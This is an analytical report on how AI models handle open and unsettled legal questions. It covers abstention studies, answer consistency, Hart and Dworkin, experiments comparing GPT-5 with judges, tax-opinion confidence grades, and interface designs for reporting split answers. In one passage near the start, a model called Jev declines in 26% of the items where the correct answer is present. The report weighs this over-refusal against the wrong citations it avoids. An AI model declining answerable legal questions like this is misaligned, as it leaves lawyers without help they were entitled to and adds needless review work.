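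A lawyer may also need the system to decline to answer when the right authority is missing. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with passages from US court opinions that cite a case. The model had to choose which of five holdings the opinion attributed to that case, or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six general models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30% to 61%. In one item, all six general models chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models answered "none".

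Jev was the most cautious of the ten models, but it also declined in 26% of the items where the correct holding was present, while every general model did so in fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious general model, Jev avoided about 129 wrong citations in the items without a correct holding but caused at least 660 more unnecessary reviews in the others. Its caution is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong citation is worse than about five unnecessary reviews. That threshold would be lower if Jev's caution also prevented wrong choices in items where the correct holding was present. The two kinds of model can also be used to check each other. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model chose the same option halved Gemini's wrong citations.

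## Should an open legal question get one steady answer?

During a robbery, a man named Deleon pointed a gun at a cashier, who obeyed his orders. US sentencing guidelines raise a robber's offense level by two if he "physically restrained" someone. Whether pointing a gun at someone counts as restraint depends on which court hears the case. Rosenbaum (2024), an appeals judge in *United States v. Deleon*, counted at least five federal appeals courts that require more than a gun and an order, and five, including her own, that do not. Another court weighs five factors.

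Both readings have sound reasons. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, objected that the broad reading would apply the increase to almost every robbery, although the drafters meant it for a special circumstance. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that bank tellers forced to the floor by a gunman could neither leave nor interfere.

A legal question is open if competent lawyers can reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the same sources and facts. This question is open for the US Supreme Court but not for a trial judge in Florida, who must follow the earlier decisions of Rosenbaum's court, the Eleventh Circuit. A model should always tell the Florida judge that the increase applies. The right answer is less clear when someone asks about US law in general.

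### The case for one answer

A judge should not add two levels for one robber and none for another who did the same thing in the same state. A model that reaches one conclusion in 70% of its answers would treat two such robbers differently 42% of the time, and nobody could give either of them a reason for the difference.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a legislature that settles its disagreement over abortion by banning it only for women born in even-numbered years. Each side gets something, yet almost everyone would object to this "checkerboard" law. Dworkin's explanation was that a government must be able to defend its treatment of every person by one coherent set of principles. A system whose decisions depend on a random seed has the same fault.

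People also plan around legal answers. A company that signs a contract in March based on legal advice needs that advice to still hold in October. A judge must either apply a sentencing increase or not, even when 14 of 20 analyses favour it and 6 do not.

Giving everyone the same answer can even be right more often than giving a mixture. Suppose 1,000 people ask the question that splits 14 to 6, and a higher court later settles it, with a 60% chance of siding with party 2. If each person gets one sampled answer, about 700 hear that party 2 should win and 300 hear that party 1 should. On average, 540 people get the right answer (0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 300). If everyone hears that party 2 should win, the average is 600.

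### The case for reporting the split

That average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. With sampled answers, either about 700 or about 300 of the 1,000 people will have heard the right conclusion, depending on what the court decides. With a uniform answer, there is a 40% chance that all 1,000 will be wrong, after signing the same contracts or dropping the same claims. If all 1,000 learn that the question is open, some can settle, buy insurance or word the contract differently.

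A bare answer also makes an open question look settled. When the models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's appeals study contradicted themselves, a legal expert found no unsound analysis on either side. The law and facts in the prompt had not determined the winner, but a client who saw only one conclusion would assume they had.

Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, illustrate how large the hidden choice can be. They asked five leading models about "efficient breach", an old dispute in contract theory. Suppose a seller has promised goods to one buyer, and another offers $50 more. Breaking the promise would cost the first buyer $20, so the seller could pay that amount in damages and still be $30 better off. Some theorists see nothing wrong with this, because the law gives the buyer money and not the goods. Others think a promise is more than an option to pay damages.

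According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a summary of the same experiment, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time in the basic version and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. A user of either model would get steady advice without learning that the other nearly always gives the opposite advice. Telling the models to act as attorneys did not reliably make their advice more alike, since it moved different model families in opposite directions. Rizner and Krzus conclude that a firm or court that picks a model is also picking a philosophy of contract. Whether to breach is partly a question of business and ethics, so the models may disagree less on narrower points of law.

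Uniform answers could also slow the correction of bad law. When Rosenbaum criticized her own court's reading, she relied partly on decisions from courts that had rejected it. If clerks at every court had consulted the same tool and received the same answer, she might have had fewer decisions to cite.

### Does a hard case have a right answer?

Whether a split in a model's answers reflects something real about the law depends partly on an older argument in legal philosophy. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and an "open texture" at the edges. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car. Whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car is much less clear, and its drafters may never have thought about either. Hart held that the judge has to choose in such a case, and that the choice can be reasonable without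 being the only one the law allows.

Hart saw a benefit in open texture as well as a drawback. A legislature could fix the meaning of "vehicle" in every detail, but it would then be deciding cases whose facts it could not foresee. Leaving some questions open lets a later official decide them once the facts are known.

Dworkin denied that judges have this freedom. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and later in *Law's Empire*, he argued that even in a hard case, one party usually has a right to win. The judge's task is to find the reading of the law that best fits past decisions and best justifies them morally. Dworkin accepted that no procedure can prove which reading that is, and that able lawyers will disagree about it, but he did not think their disagreement showed that there was no right answer.

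If Hart is right, a model that finds for party 2 in all 20 runs on an open question has made a choice that the law leaves to a judge. The answer may be correct if Dworkin is right, but repeating it does not support it further. Support comes from the argument about how well each reading fits and justifies the earlier decisions, so even someone who believes that open legal questions have right answers has good reason to want that argument along with the answer.

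### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

Judge Kevin Newsom, who sat on the same panel as Rosenbaum, wrote a concurring opinion about how models' answers vary. He had asked Claude twice for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" and got two slightly different replies, which worried him. He then put the question to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, opening a new chat every time.

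The 30 answers differed in length and in the number of examples, but all described restraint by tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. Newsom took this "common core" as a reason for more confidence, and wrote that wildly different answers would have been a reason for less. He also came to see the small differences as a virtue. He reasoned that if he could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase means, no two answers would match word for word, but together they would reveal a shared meaning.

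In this report's terms, Newsom found that the wording varied but the conclusion did not. The comparison with a survey is the weak part of his argument, because ten answers from one model are not like answers from ten people. He also asked for a definition, not whether Deleon had restrained the cashier, and acknowledged that other researchers ask the second kind of question. The difference matters because some of Claude's answers listed confining a person to a limited space, an example a prosecutor could use against a robber who blocks the door. The definition the models agreed on was also not the law that governed the case, since the Eleventh Circuit's precedents did not require physical contact.

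*Generative Misinterpretation* responds that consistency is not evidence of correctness. Repeating the question showed Newsom that the models reliably produced a definition matching his expectations, and the article raises the question of what he would have done if they had reliably produced a different one. The definition also matched dictionary definitions of the two words separately, which gave him another check, but that check would have worked just as well with one answer as with 30.

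The article also reran the questions from Newsom's earlier case, *Snell*, where he had asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Over 1,000 repetitions with a version of GPT-3.5, his formal wording produced "yes" about twice as often as "no". When the first question became "whats landscaping mean?", "no" was six times as common as "yes". The model is obsolete, but the experiment shows why agreement under one wording is a weak test. Making the method predictable would not be enough either, because, as the article points out, even an arbitrary rule that the party with the longer name always wins would be perfectly predictable.

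The fact that a legal question is open is not by itself a reason to keep random variation in a model's answers. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who favours a larger role for AI in judging, has suggested adding a random ideological factor to a model's outputs to preserve the diversity of the bench. *Generative Misinterpretation* responds that diversity is valuable because judges approach a case in different ways, not because they reach different results. By the same reasoning, if a model's answers split 14 to 6, the six minority answers are useful for the arguments they contain, and giving three in ten clients the minority conclusion at random would waste those arguments.

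Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that judges should not ask a chatbot what a legal term means, however steady its answers, because its training does not make it an authority on ordinary usage. Developers adjust chatbots with examples that people have rated, and some of those ratings are poor. In one public dataset, a model asked for rhymes with "flung" offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung", and raters gave this the second-highest mark for helpfulness. Models' answers about language can also conflict with how they use it. In earlier research that the paper cites, models generally gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, but their answers could contradict those probabilities when they were asked whether a sentence was good English.

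If this is right, a vote share over 20 such questions precisely measures the wrong thing. Waldon and colleagues do see a use for models as "dialectical partners" that help a judge find arguments she has overlooked. *Generative Misinterpretation* makes a similar proposal but warns that a judge who asks for the best case on each side may find one more persuasive. This doesn't show that the model would reach that conclusion or that the conclusion is correct, because the model may have written a weak version of the other case.

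### GPT-5 and the 61 judges

The results in *Silicon Formalism* look like a strong argument for steady answers. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 eight versions of the Kansas and Nebraska accident case and ran each 25 times with different seeds. The versions changed where the accident happened, which state's court heard the case and which party seemed more sympathetic (for example, a paramedic or a drug dealer). GPT-5 kept its perfect score across all 200 runs at a temperature of 1.0, while the judges scored 52%.

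In half of the runs, the court sat in Wyoming, which uses the accident-location rule. That rule determines the answer, so any other result is a mistake. A party in such a case has good reason to want GPT-5's consistency if it comes with an understanding of the rule. GPT-4.1 was just as consistent without that understanding. It never followed Wyoming's rule and always followed South Dakota's looser standard, perhaps because it always chose the law of the state where both parties lived.

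The experiment's designers counted only the law of the parties' shared home state as correct under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran are not sure that the standard is so strict. One judge in the experiment chose Kansas law for two Nebraskans because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, and called their shared home state "trivial" by comparison. If that reading is legitimate, more than one answer was permissible, and GPT-5 gave the same one in all 100 of its South Dakota rulings.

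The judges' departures from the law also tended to favor the injured woman. Her losses for pain, scarring and the like came to $750,000, three times the Kansas limit. The law called for this limit in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. The gap was 17 percentage points under South Dakota's standard and 8 under Wyoming's rule, which suggests that some judges used their discretion under the standard to compensate her fully.

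Posner and Saran do not simply prefer the model, partly for this reason. Legal realists, who study what judges do as well as what they write, have long argued that such departures from the formal law help the law develop and keep the public's acceptance. On that view, a judge who never departs from the formal law could endanger the rule of law. In 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit because it violated the right to a jury trial. Changes like this begin when a lawyer argues that the existing answer is wrong.

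The realist defence has limits, though. Posner and Saran note that some judges may have made mistakes, most often about where the injured woman lived, and a party who loses because of such a mistake gains nothing from judicial discretion. Posner and Saran end their paper by asking, without answering, whether models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

It may also be hard to build a model that departs from the rules the way judges do. In their earlier war crimes study, Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the professional judges, but it continued to resemble the law students in the same experiment. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked the audience whether they would want law students as judges.

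### How tax lawyers report doubt

Lawyers already have a way to give one conclusion and disclose how firm it is. In the United States, written tax opinions use a scale of standard phrases to state how likely a court would be to uphold the client's position. The tax regulations give a number only for "more likely than not", which they define as a chance above 50%. The other figures below are rough values that practitioners use.

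| Level of opinion | Approximate chance that the position is correct |
|---|---|
| "Will" | 90% to 95% |
| "Should" | 70% to 75% or more |
| "More likely than not" | Over 50% |
| "Substantial authority" | About 40% |
| "Reasonable basis" | 20% to 25% |

The grade affects whether a taxpayer who loses owes a penalty as well as the tax. The taxpayer can generally avoid a penalty for a large understatement if substantial authority supported the position. To avoid that penalty, a weaker position must have a reasonable basis and be disclosed on the return. Under the regulations, lawyers must weigh the authorities on both sides and ignore the chance that nobody will audit the return. The regulations also allow opposite positions on the same item to each have substantial authority, so the system has a formal way to describe an open question.

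A model's vote share can't be read directly as one of these grades. A 14-to-6 split is a 70% vote share, and a 70% chance of being right would be close to a "should" opinion. But in the invented record of 200 disputes used earlier, the majority answer matched the reference outcome in only 60% of the 40 disputes that split this way. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, so the split would not securely support even "more likely than not".

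Most tax positions never reach a court, so it is hard to tell whether "should" opinions are right three times in four, as the grade implies. Clients can also shop for a favourable grade, as promoters of tax shelters did around 2000. An advocate might similarly rerun a model with different seeds to get a favourable answer. But a lawyer signs the tax opinion, explains the grade and can face penalties or a lawsuit if she was careless.

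### Four ways to report a 14-to-6 split

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, use Newsom's two opinions to argue that interface design shapes how judges rely on a model. A chat window that returns one fluent paragraph doesn't show that another run might have reached a different conclusion.

Dustin, the Arizona repairman, crashed into Laura in Oregon on his way to a job in Washington. Suppose that 14 of 20 analyses find that her claim arises out of his Oregon business, which would give Oregon's courts jurisdiction, and six find that it does not. A system could report this split in at least four ways.

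| Form | What the user reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion | Oregon has jurisdiction. | Looks the same as a 20-to-0 result |
| Conclusion with vote share | Oregon has jurisdiction (14 of 20 analyses). | Invites the user to read 70% as the chance of winning |
| Both best arguments | For: he was travelling for his repair business in a state where he does repairs. Against: the job was in Washington, and no Oregon customer was involved. | Can make a settled question look open |
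| Referral | A lawyer must decide whether the claim arises out of his Oregon business. | Takes time and offers no help with the answer |

The forms can also be combined, and which combination works best depends on what the user has to do next.

An adviser should give a graded conclusion, say which point it depends on and look for a way around the doubt. If Laura's lawyer reads only that Oregon has jurisdiction, Laura will sue there. If the judge then agrees with the six, she loses months and may miss the deadline for suing elsewhere. A lawyer who knows about the split will ask whether another court would avoid the problem. Under the simplified rule, Arizona has jurisdiction because Dustin lives there, regardless of how the crash relates to his business. Laura could therefore sue in Arizona instead, and the only drawback may be a longer journey.

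The user of a research tool will make the judgment herself, so the tool should give her both arguments, with the authorities for each sorted by court. For a Florida lawyer with a client like Deleon, it should first state that the increase applies under binding precedent. It should then describe the disagreement among the other courts, because she may want to preserve the point for appeal. The vote share is the least useful item to her because it describes the model rather than the law. Where the sources settle the question, the tool should give only the settled answer.

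A decision-maker has to produce one outcome, but a person should choose it when the analyses disagree on an open question. If an agency finds the same disagreement in 1,000 applications, its officials can decide the disputed point once instead of reviewing every file separately. They can then publish their reading with the reasons and the best argument against it, and have the software apply it to everyone. This treats applicants equally and lets them know what to challenge on appeal. Fixing a random seed would also treat them equally, but nobody would have made the decision or could explain it.

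Posner said in his lecture that he wants "a human to flip the coin" in close cases so that people can argue about the result, the University of Chicago Law School reports. He was speaking figuratively, since Virginia's highest court removed Judge Shull for tossing a real coin. Because the decision-maker was a person, the court could remove him, and it had a written record to judge him by.

In Deleon's case, Judges Newsom and Rosenbaum both accepted that precedent required the calculation that produced a longer sentence, so Deleon received the same treatment as earlier robbers in the circuit. But they also both wrote that the precedents were wrong and that the full court should reconsider them, which gave the next defendant's lawyer an argument to start from.
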